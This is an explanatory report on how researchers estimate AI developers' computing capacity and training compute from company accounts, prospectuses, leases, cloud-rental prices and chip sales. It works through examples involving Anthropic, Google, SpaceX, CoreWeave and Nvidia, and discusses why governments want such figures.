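# Estimating AI Training Compute from Financial and Leasing Records

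## What the records are and why they reveal computing capacity

When AI developers buy or rent computing power, or "compute", the transactions leave records such as company accounts, stock-market prospectuses, leases, loan agreements and cloud bills. Researchers use these records to estimate how much compute a developer has, or how much went into a particular model, because developers publish so little. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in its announcement *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years, and that it did so in gigawatts of electrical power rather than in chips.

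Spending is easier to see because the money passes through chip makers, lenders, landlords and cloud companies, many of which are listed and must by law report what they sell, own and owe. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites the prospectus of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the second quarter of 2026, the company paid $5.6 billion for compute, its largest operating expense, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

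### Chips, data centres and units

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, a design that began in video rendering). Google's chips are called TPUs, and Amazon's are called Trainium. Several chips sit in a server, servers stack into racks, and racks fill a data centre. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) divides a data centre into the computer hardware and the supporting infrastructure: power supply, cooling, network connections, security and backup generators. This division matters when reading the records because the two parts often belong to different companies. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, one of the largest sites, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and a plot larger than 450 football pitches, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

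AI companies use the same chips for training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using vast amounts of data. Experiments come before the final training run. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by Epoch AI, counts trial runs at various scales as experiments, and also includes the generation of synthetic data and the training of models that the company never releases. Inference means running a finished model for its users.

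How a company divides its chips' time among research, training and inference is hard to see from outside, and it differs from company to company. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) thought that inference took most of the world's AI compute, citing among other things Amazon's estimate that inference made up 90% of its cloud workload. The share appears to be lower at the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute for inference in 2025 and half for research and training, with a larger share for research and training the year before. A correct count of a company's chips therefore does not show how much training it did.

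Two of the units look alike and are often confused. FLOP (floating-point operations) is a count of arithmetic operations, and it is the usual measure of how much computation a training run took. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can perform each second.

Since chips differ in speed, researchers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines one H100e as the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 has a peak speed about 2.3 times as high, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Real workloads reach only a fraction of a chip's peak speed, and that fraction is called its utilisation. A GPU-hour, the usual unit of cloud pricing, is one chip available for one hour, whether busy or idle. An H100 running at its peak for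 that hour would perform about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

Data-centre companies mostly quote megawatts. Pilz and Heim call power capacity one of the most useful proxies for compute, because operators hardly ever publish FLOP/s, but they warn that newer chips do more with each watt and that a quoted figure may include cooling or spare capacity. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead. For a single H100 the layers look like this:

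- the chip alone draws up to 700 watts;
- with its share of the server around it, 1,275 watts;
- with network switches and other computing equipment, about 1,450 watts, which is its IT power;
- with the rest of the building, somewhere between 1,600 and 2,500 watts, if the overhead multiplies IT power by 1.1 to 1.7, the range in Epoch AI's models.

A site reported as 100 megawatts could hold about 69,000 H100s if the figure is IT power, or as few as 40,000 if it is facility power. Press releases often omit this distinction.

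### The chain of payments

A chip may change hands several times between the factory and the AI developer, and each time someone records a payment. Anthropic is a good example because its suppliers' filings in 2026 cover every step. The filings describe separate deals, though, so the chips at one step are not necessarily the same ones as at the next.

The chain starts with the chip maker's sales. Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs. For the quarter to 3 May 2026, Broadcom (2026) reported $15.0 billion of semiconductor revenue, up 79% from a year earlier, and attributed the growth mainly to custom AI chips and AI networking. The report does not give the number of chips, but it discloses that a single unnamed distributor accounted for 42% of the company's total revenue. Inventory nearly doubled in six months, from $2.3 billion to $4.3 billion, in preparation for larger shipments of AI chips, so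 the accounts also hint at future supply. Chip makers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that this customer can be a firm that assembles servers, in which case the sale appears in the accounts before the eventual owner can use the chips.

The next party is the owner, which may be a cloud company, a technology giant or, increasingly, a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for one transaction. The SPV borrows money, buys the chips and leases them out. In the July 2026 financial newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors traced an SPV that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion (a "backstop"). The evidence is spread across the filings of Google, Broadcom and two investment firms. Broadcom's filing refers only to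 "a customer", but its press release about the same financing names Anthropic.

Ordinary cloud companies borrow against their chips too. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, had $7.9 billion of debt when it filed to go public in March 2025 and about $35.1 billion in June 2026, according to Lockwood. Lockwood compiled CoreWeave's loans from its filings and lists GPUs as collateral for several of them. Customer contracts can also support a loan, as they do for the $2.6 billion facility that the law firm Kirkland & Ellis announced in *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026).

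The chips then go into a building that often has a different owner. TeraWulf, a data-centre landlord, disclosed in July 2026 that Anthropic had taken a 20-year lease on roughly 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, with delivery between late 2027 and early 2028. A lease like this gives power and dates but need not mention chips.

Cloud companies sell access to chips online, and their records give monthly payments or megawatts in operation. SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two groups of data centres. That would come to about $45 billion over three years, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. By October the two companies had signed further deals, and Forlini found a total of up to $120.5 billion through 2029 in Anthropic's prospectus. CoreWeave publishes combined totals for all its customers.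 At the end of 2025 it had more than 850 megawatts in operation, about 3.1 gigawatts under contract, and $66.8 billion of revenue still to come from signed contracts.

The developer is last in the chain, and its accounts may show little hardware. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). An estimate based only on the company's purchases would miss almost everything it uses.

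The chain can also be much shorter. When Google puts its own TPUs in its own building for its own researchers, no outside landlord or cloud company sends a bill, and the records shrink to a few lines in the group's accounts. A long chain creates a risk of double counting. One batch of chips can appear as Broadcom's revenue, as the asset behind an SPV's debt and as Anthropic's lease commitment, and adding up the three would count the same chips three times.

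### Types of record

| Record | Who holds it | Public? | What quantity it carries | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Chip makers, cloud companies, landlords, developers | Yes, if the company is listed | Revenue, capital expenditure, depreciation, inventory, future contracts | Five to six weeks after a quarter, about two months after a year |
| Stock-market prospectuses | The company going public and its regulator | Yes, after a confidential review | Compute costs, commitments, suppliers, lease terms | Once, often months after the first draft |
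| Leases | Landlord and tenant | Sometimes, as a summary in a listed company's filing | Megawatts, rent, length, delivery dates | Soon after signing, often a year or more before the capacity exists |
| Loan and collateral filings | Lenders, borrowers, registers of secured debts | In part | Sum borrowed, term, assets pledged | Days or weeks after the loan; totals each quarter |
| Cloud bills | Cloud company and customer | No, though totals reach the press | GPU-hours, prices, sums paid | Monthly for the two parties; months later, if ever, for outsiders |
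| Bank payments | Banks | No, though authorities can obtain them | Amount, date, payer, payee | At once for the bank; later for authorities |
| Purchase and customs records | Buyers, sellers, shippers, customs services | Mostly no; some countries release shipment data | Units, declared value, origin, destination | Within days for customs; weeks or months for others |

The delays for accounts are based on two typical filings. Broadcom's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to 1 February is dated 11 March, and CoreWeave's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) for the year to 31 December is dated 2 March. The delay for prospectuses is less predictable. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft, and the document became public on 26 October.

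Whether a public record names a deal depends on materiality, the filing company's judgement of what a reasonable investor would want to know, so the largest deals can be the hardest to find. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors looked for Anthropic's suppliers before Anthropic had made any public filings of its own. Google and Amazon had the two largest deals but reported them only within much larger totals, while the filings for the smaller SpaceX and TeraWulf deals included a customer's name and a figure. A CoreWeave contract that the press valued at $6.8 billion appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings. The newsletter also counted 999 filings that mentioned Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, but the great majority came from investment funds reporting their shareholdings and contained no information about chips.

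### From money to quantity

Nearly all the methods estimate quantity by dividing money by a unit price. The price may be per chip, per GPU-hour or per megawatt, depending on the record. For example, a company that pays $17.5 million a year for cloud computing at $2 per GPU-hour gets about 8.8 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 1,000 GPUs running around the clock.

The result of the division needs three corrections, which are harder than the division itself. The first is for timing, because chips that a company has paid for may not be installed yet. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters from the chip maker's sale to first use, which matters a lot when a fleet is growing several-fold in a year. The second is for ownership, because a special-purpose vehicle or joint venture may own chips that are usually attributed to a well-known company. The third is for use,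 because owners rent out some of their chips and use others for work other than training.

Google owns far more computing capacity than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 3.4 million were running after allowing for the deployment lag. Google DeepMind could use perhaps 1.6 million of those running, and the rest served cloud customers or Google's other products. The 90% interval for the laboratory's share is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish that share and the estimate involves, by Epoch's own account, significant guesswork.

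### Three different targets

Those figures for Google answer two separate questions, and there is a third that people often run together with them.

Capacity owned is the stock of chips that belongs to a company. It is the quantity that company accounts reflect most directly. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

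Capacity used by one developer is the stock of chips available to that developer, whoever owns them. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and it owned almost none of that capacity. It is debatable whether chips count as OpenAI's when Microsoft uses them to run an OpenAI model for its own customers, and the choice may change a developer's estimate by 10–25%.

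The compute used in one training run is a total in FLOP, while the other two quantities are stocks of chips with a speed in FLOP/s. Converting a stock to a total requires knowing how many of the chips were used, for how long and at what utilisation, and financial records seldom contain any of these. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. By the end of that year the company had somewhere between 500,000 and 800,000 H100e, so treating its whole fleet as the training cluster would have overstated the cluster's size by a factor of thirty or more.

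### Why governments and researchers want the numbers

Sastry and colleagues have made the fullest case for governing compute. They argued that compute matters to what AI systems can do, since the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and models trained with more of it had been reliably more capable. They also argued that authorities can control compute in ways they cannot control AI's other ingredients. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they use so much power and space. The holder of a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of a published algorithm can copy it again for free. Chips can also be counted, and their speeds are listed on specification sheets.

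The supply chain is also very narrow. TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML could build, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. This is perhaps the most useful of these properties for someone working from financial records, because a handful of sellers' accounts cover most of the world's supply.

Several laws, including the European Union's AI Act, use training compute as a trigger for extra duties, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Researchers also want training compute figures for forecasting and for seeing which companies and countries can build the most capable systems.

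Sastry and colleagues raise several objections to their own case. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a threshold fixed in FLOP goes out of date, and some specialised models could be dangerous despite using little compute. These objections concern how to interpret a compute figure, so they would apply equally to one that a developer reported itself.

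The same paper lists estimation from public information first among its ways of making AI development visible to governments, but calls it too coarse to suffice alone. It can show who has a lot of compute, but is much weaker at showing what they are doing with it, since most developers rent their chips and knowing who owns a data centre may not reveal whose model is running there. The paper proposes that cloud companies verify who their customers are and report the largest users to a regulator, because cloud companies know both the customer's name and the number of hours billed.

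## From cloud bills to numbers of chips

Outsiders rarely see a cloud bill, but company filings and news reports often give a developer's total spending on computing for a quarter or a year. These totals matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic because, as Epoch AI points out, they rent nearly all their hardware. To convert a total into a number of chips, a researcher works out the developer's annual rate of spending on a particular date and divides it by the cost of renting one chip for a year.

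### The formula

A customer who reserves a chip for a year pays for all 8,760 hours. Therefore:

> chips in H100e = spending run rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The run rate is spending at one moment, expressed as an annual amount. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle in 2024 to train its Grok 2 model. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of that size costs about $350 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. Dividing the $350 million by the annual price of one chip gives about 20,000 chips. The estimate is inversely proportional to the price, so wrongly assuming $1 an hour would double it to 40,000.

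Prices for other chips must first be converted to prices per H100e-hour. Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that succeeded the H100's Hopper generation, counts as 2.53 H100e, so a GB200 at $3.30 an hour costs $1.30 per H100e-hour.

The result covers everything on the bill, both training and inference. In Anthropic's case, it also includes the chips that run the Claude models cloud companies resell.

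### From an annual total to a year-end rate

When spending is growing quickly, the total for a year is a poor guide to spending in December. Suppose that a company starts the year spending at an annual rate r, and that the rate grows exponentially, so that after a fraction t of the year it has reached r × e<sup>gt</sup>. Adding up the whole year gives a total of r × (e<sup>g</sup> − 1) ÷ g. The rate on the last day is r × e<sup>g</sup>, so:

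> year-end run rate = annual total × g ÷ (1 − e<sup>−g</sup>)

The growth rate g comes from comparing two consecutive annual totals. If growth is steady, the second total is e<sup>g</sup> times the first.

Epoch AI uses this approach to estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024, for which it has no figure in megawatts. The technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The ratio is 2.72, so g, its natural logarithm, is 1.00. The year-end rate is then $2.5 billion × 1.00 ÷ 0.632, or about $4 billion a year. Using the unadjusted $2.5 billion in the formula would undercount the chips by more than a third.

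But Epoch AI thinks growth was probably faster during 2025 than the average implied by the two totals. If so, more of the 2025 money came late in the year, and the rate at the start was lower. Its median for this adjustment is 1.16 times the average growth rate. The rate at the start of a year is the total × g ÷ (e<sup>g</sup> − 1), so the 2025 total gives $6.8 billion × 1.16 ÷ 2.19, or $3.6 billion. The model, which draws its inputs from ranges instead of fixing them, has a median of $3.58 billion.

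The median price in the same model is $1.95 per H100e-hour, so one H100e costs about $17,100 a year. Dividing $3.58 billion by that gives about 209,000 H100e.

### What an hour costs

The largest customers negotiate their prices privately, so researchers have to infer them from advertised prices or from what other customers pay. Epoch AI started its 2024 estimate from the price of one-year H100 rentals, which fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, since it commits for several years and uses many of Google's and Amazon's own chips, which are cheaper. But the reported spending may include costs other than chip-hours, which would raise the effective price.

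The discount for custom chips could be large. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimates that a Google TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. But that is the owner's cost, and nobody outside Google and Anthropic knows how much of the saving Google passes on.

SemiAnalysis also surveys rental prices. In August 2025 its figures for three-year rentals were $1.30 an hour for an H100, $1.60 for an H200 (an H100 with more memory), $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. Epoch AI converted these to between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100e-hour, and used a range of $1.20 to $1.50 for computing that Meta rents on contracts of about six years.

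By the autumn of 2026 prices were much higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, based on an index of transactions at "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The median advertised price was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers. For newer chips, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300 in late November.

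| Date | Chip and type of price | Per GPU-hour | Per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100, one-year rental | about $3 | about $3 |
| 2024 | H100, one-year rental | low $2s | low $2s |
| August 2025 | H100, three-year rental | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| August 2025 | GB200, three-year rental | $3.30 | $1.30 |
| August 2025 | GB300, three-year rental | $3.96 | $1.57 |
| October 2026 | H100, transaction index | $2.74 | $2.74 |
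| October 2026 | H100, median advertised | $3.53 | $3.53 |
| November 2026 | B200, implied price | $9.52 | about $3.80 |
| November 2026 | B300, implied price | $10.85 | about $4.30 |

The last two conversions assume that a B200 and a B300 each count as much as the closely related GB200. The rows are also not strictly comparable, since a three-year commitment normally costs less per hour than a short rental. That difference must explain some of the apparent doubling in the H100's price between August 2025 and October 2026, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

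Better data are becoming available. Silicon Data, an index publisher, lists daily rental indexes for six types of chip on its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page, with separate H100 series for neoclouds and for the largest cloud companies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes figures for May and November 2026 that separate spot rentals, which involve no commitment, from one-year and two-year contracts. Researchers need that separation because the formula should use the price the developer agreed to at signing for its contract length.

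### Contracts with a known number of chips

A few contracts disclose both the payment and the number of chips, so they can be used to test the method. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) describes one that runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and covers roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI presumes these are Blackwells, which would make them about 280,000 H100e.

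Google's payments come to $11.04 billion a year, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Someone who knew only the payments and used the 2025 range of $1.20 to $1.50 would have estimated between 840,000 and 1.05 million H100e, at least three times the true number. The presumption about the chip type cannot explain the overestimate. If the chips were older Hoppers, Google would be paying almost $11.50 per H100e-hour, and the overestimate would be even larger.

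Rising market prices probably explain most of the gap. At the B300's late-November price, 110,000 chips would cost $871 million a month, only about 5% less than Google pays. The two companies had agreed on their price by early June, so the match is less close than it appears. Still, a researcher with an up-to-date price for the right chip would have come close to the actual number of chips.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) provides further evidence of scarcity. It recounts an exchange between SpaceX and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about SpaceX's similar deal with Anthropic. SpaceX's lawyers wrote that the company could easily find other customers for the capacity, given the "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". This claim supported their argument that SpaceX did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to file the contracts. But SpaceX could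 charge three times the previous year's price, so it presumably could have found other customers.

Contract length may also affect the price. SpaceX's cloud agreements generally let either side leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, while the 2025 band is for commitments of several years. Customers usually pay more for the freedom to leave. But Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term in the Anthropic deal, and a seller that expects prices to keep rising would want a short term. It is therefore unclear whether the price includes a premium for flexibility.

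The unit of measurement explains some of the rest. H100e measures only peak speed on 8-bit numbers, but Blackwells also have more memory and can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which many models now use. In August 2025 a GB200 and an H100 cost the same per H100e-hour. In the autumn of 2026 Blackwells cost roughly 40 to 60% more per H100e-hour, if the two kinds of index are comparable. Using a single price per H100e-hour will therefore overstate the size of a fleet of new chips and understate the size of a fleet of old ones.

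SpaceX's first contract with Anthropic shows the effect of a mixed fleet. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs in two groups of data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus has 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells. If Anthropic rented all of those and the other 95,000 chips were Blackwells, it had about 516,000 H100e and paid about $3.30 per H100e-hour, well below Google's price. The 2025 band would have overstated this fleet too, by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8.

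Pricing the two generations separately gives a much closer estimate. At $2.74 an hour for each Hopper and $9.52 for each Blackwell, Anthropic's mix would cost about $1.27 billion a month, almost exactly what it agreed to pay. The fit is partly luck, since those prices date from five or six months after the deal. But the calculation shows that the two SpaceX contracts are consistent with each other once we account for the age of the chips.

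These contracts can help estimate how many chips other customers rent from the same seller. SpaceX also rents capacity to Reflection AI, a start-up that builds models, for $150 million a month. At Google's price, that would rent about 46,000 H100e, or about 18,000 Blackwells.

### The enlarged SpaceX deal

By October 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX had amended and extended their agreements. Under the new terms, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's prospectus, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The filing doesn't give the number of chips, so it has to be estimated with the formula. The annual total of $37.2 billion would be enough to rent about 940,000 H100e at Google's $4.50 per H100e-hour, or nearly 1.3 million at the June contract's $3.30. The lower figure seems more likely if most of the added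 chips are Blackwells.

The 2025 band would give between 2.8 and 3.5 million H100e, which is more than the seller could supply. Epoch AI expects Colossus II to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which together with Colossus makes about 2.1 million, some of it promised to Google. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, gives Musk's higher target of more than a million GPUs at Colossus II by the end of 2026. A million Blackwells would be about 2.5 million H100e, still too few. Checking a result against what the seller could physically supply takes little effort, and it would have caught the error even without a chip count.

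The $3.1 billion is a rate for December, and Anthropic was paying less before then. In its third-quarter accounts, SpaceX attributes 34.5% of its revenue, or about $1.68 billion a month, to an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg reported in late October that Customer B is Anthropic. The amount falls between the June and October rates, as expected if SpaceX was still handing over capacity.

An announced contract's average annual value can far exceed what the customer is actually paying. Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave that runs to the end of 2031 and averages about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 listed only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, that each supplied more than 10% of its $2 billion of revenue. Epoch AI infers that Meta was then spending at most $800 million a year, about a third of the deal's annual average. The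 formula therefore works for contracts only after their value is adjusted to reflect actual payments.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Until October 2026, estimates of Anthropic's spending depended on leaks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) replaced some of the leaked figures with official ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 and $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025.

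The filing also allows a split by quarter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. Revenue was $376 million, so the expense was about $0.94 billion. Subtracting that from the half-year total gives the second quarter's expense. For 2026, the second quarter's $5.6 billion is known, so subtracting it from the half-year total gives the first quarter's. Assuming steady growth between the known quarters gives estimates for the second half of 2025.

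| Quarter | Compute expense | At an annual rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.94 billion | $3.8 billion | revenue × cost per dollar |
| Q2 2025 | $1.39 billion | $5.6 billion | half-year total less Q1 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.9 billion | $7.5 billion | interpolated |
| Q4 2025 | $2.5 billion | $10.0 billion | interpolated |
| Q1 2026 | $3.3 billion | $13.4 billion | half-year total less Q2 |
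| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22.4 billion | reported |

The four quarters of 2025 add up to about $6.7 billion, close to the $6.8 billion that The Information had reported. Press reports of around $6 billion in planned spending for the second quarter of 2026 were also nearly right. These comparisons assume that "compute and infrastructure" in the prospectus means much the same as "cloud compute" in the leaks, which is plausible for a company that owned so little hardware.

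Some press figures are less reliable. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion as the computing and infrastructure cost of research and development alone in the first half of 2026. That is more than the $8.945 billion total for all purposes, so it may include other research costs, such as salaries. Using it in the formula would overstate the number of chips used for research.

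The half-year figures can also be used to test the run-rate interpolation. Under smooth growth from 2024 to 2025, Anthropic would have spent about $2.56 billion in the first half of 2025. With Epoch AI's adjustment for faster growth within the year, it would have spent $2.43 billion. It actually spent $2.33 billion, so the adjustment was in the right direction but slightly too small. Fitting the curve to the half-year figure and the $6.8 billion total lowers the run rate at the end of 2024 to about $3.3 billion. At $1.95 an hour, that is about 194,000 H100e, compared with the earlier estimate of 209,000. The error in the spending rate was about 7%, which is small for an estimate based on two leaked numbers and a guess about the shape of the curve.

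For the end of 2025, the rate between the fourth quarter and the next is about $11.6 billion a year. At $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, this corresponds to 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's median for that date, which relies mainly on electrical power, is 1.19 million. The two estimates would match if Anthropic paid about $1.11 per H100e-hour, slightly below the assumed price range, as one might expect for a customer that uses so many custom chips.

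The second quarter of 2026 is harder to interpret. Spending at an annual rate of $22.4 billion would rent 1.9 million H100e at $1.34 an hour, Epoch AI's median price for 2025, but only 570,000 at Google's $4.50. The lower number can be right only if Anthropic lost about half its fleet in a few months while its spending rose sharply. If Anthropic still had at least the 1.19 million H100e it had the previous December, it paid no more than about $2.15 an hour on average. Presumably, much of the fleet was still on contracts from cheaper years, and only the newest additions were rented at 2026 prices.

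This makes the method less accurate when prices move sharply. The bill reflects an average of old and new contract prices, while surveys and indexes mostly track new ones. When prices are rising, dividing the whole bill by the current price gives too few chips, and dividing a new contract by last year's price gives too many. A careful estimate would price each large contract separately, at the rate for its date, length and type of chip. Anthropic's prospectus helps by naming the main suppliers, but it gives little information on prices per chip.

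The prospectus also discloses much larger future commitments. Forlini puts them at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and up to $750 billion with leased chips, and Parekh puts the total at about $800 billion. The differences seem to come mainly from which leases and later options each writer includes. None of these totals can go directly into the formula, because the contracts begin at different times between 2026 and 2031 and, according to Forlini, the earlier ones last from one to 20 years.

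Dividing a commitment by a price gives chip-hours, and the number of chips depends on how many years they cover. The SpaceX agreements have a ceiling of $120.5 billion. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, this buys about 27 billion H100e-hours, which could be 940,000 chips for a little over three years or twice as many for half as long. In September, less than a month before the public filing, 凤凰网 reported a lower ceiling of $84.5 billion from a draft of the prospectus. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic may never spend most of the money.

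A schedule of payments by year would remove much of this uncertainty. The prospectus has a table for one, but Cape Fear Advisors found it blank in the October version. Anthropic has kept revising the document since then, and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

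## From chip sales, capital spending and depreciation to chips owned

Researchers can learn little from cloud bills about companies that own their chips, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX. They can instead start from chip makers' sales, the owner's spending on equipment, or the depreciation the owner books each year. All three methods again divide an amount of money by a unit price, but companies disclose more of the input for some methods than for others.

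### From a chip maker's revenue to chips sold

For each type of chip in each quarter:

> chips sold = AI chip revenue × that type's share of the revenue ÷ its average price

Nvidia reports quarterly revenue for "compute", a line that excludes most networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data assumes that 95–99% of this revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

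| Period | Nvidia's compute revenue |
|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $111.0 billion |

The other two inputs are estimates. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, though its executives give many hints on earnings calls. Chip prices come from analysts and the press.

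Estimates of chips sold and their computing capacity depend on the mix of chips, as the quarter to April 2025 shows. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, a much slower chip made for China. This was about 13% of compute revenue, so the total was about $35 billion. Blackwells made up nearly 70%, and the remaining 17% or so was presumably ordinary Hoppers. Epoch AI's central prices are about $37,000 for a Blackwell, $25,600 for a Hopper and $11,400 for an H20. Dividing each chip's revenue by its price gives roughly 660,000 Blackwells, 230,000 Hoppers and 400,000 H20s. H20s were nearly a third of the chips but about an eighth of the revenue. Dividing the whole $35 billion by the Blackwell price would give too few chips and too much computing capacity.

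Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had sold four million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and about $126 billion, or about $29,000 each. Part of the gap may be rounding, and part may be that Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so its compute revenue includes other components. Huang counted three million Blackwells, while the model gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. Rounding doesn't explain this difference, because Huang counted six million dies (the pieces of silicon, two to a chip), and 2.5 million chips would have been five million dies. Still, errors of 7% and 15% in the chip counts are small for a model built on analysts' prices and remarks on earnings calls.

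Google's TPUs need more guesswork. Broadcom, which supplies them, had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, including networking. Its executives have put the custom-chip share at around 65%, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. There is no published price per TPU, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

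> price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. With a 60% margin, Google would pay $11,500 to $13,750. The model's median is $12,000, and outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

The mix of TPU generations is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision that assumed faster adoption of newer TPUs. The revision raised the estimated computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5% and their total cost by 3%. Total spending therefore constrains the chip count much more tightly than the computing capacity.

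Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, publishes its unit sales, which came to 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, then divided the relevant revenue by the remaining 110,000 to get an average price of about $8,500 per chip. In yuan, this was 26% higher than the 2024 price, when a single customer supplied 79% of revenue and could probably demand a discount. Applying the 2024 price to 2025 revenue would therefore have overestimated the number of chips by 26%.

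Amazon does not sell its Trainium chips, so their number cannot be estimated from sales revenue. Epoch AI first estimated from data centres and analysts' reports that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

The main designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them that year. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it. The chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts before overhead for servers and buildings, about twice New York City's average consumption, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The total leaves out smaller designers, whose chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's stock.

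### Sharing the chips among buyers

The next step is to multiply the number of chips sold by each buyer's share. Nvidia does not name its largest customers, but for most of 2025 it said that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip ownership data takes these companies to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and counts Meta in addition to them.

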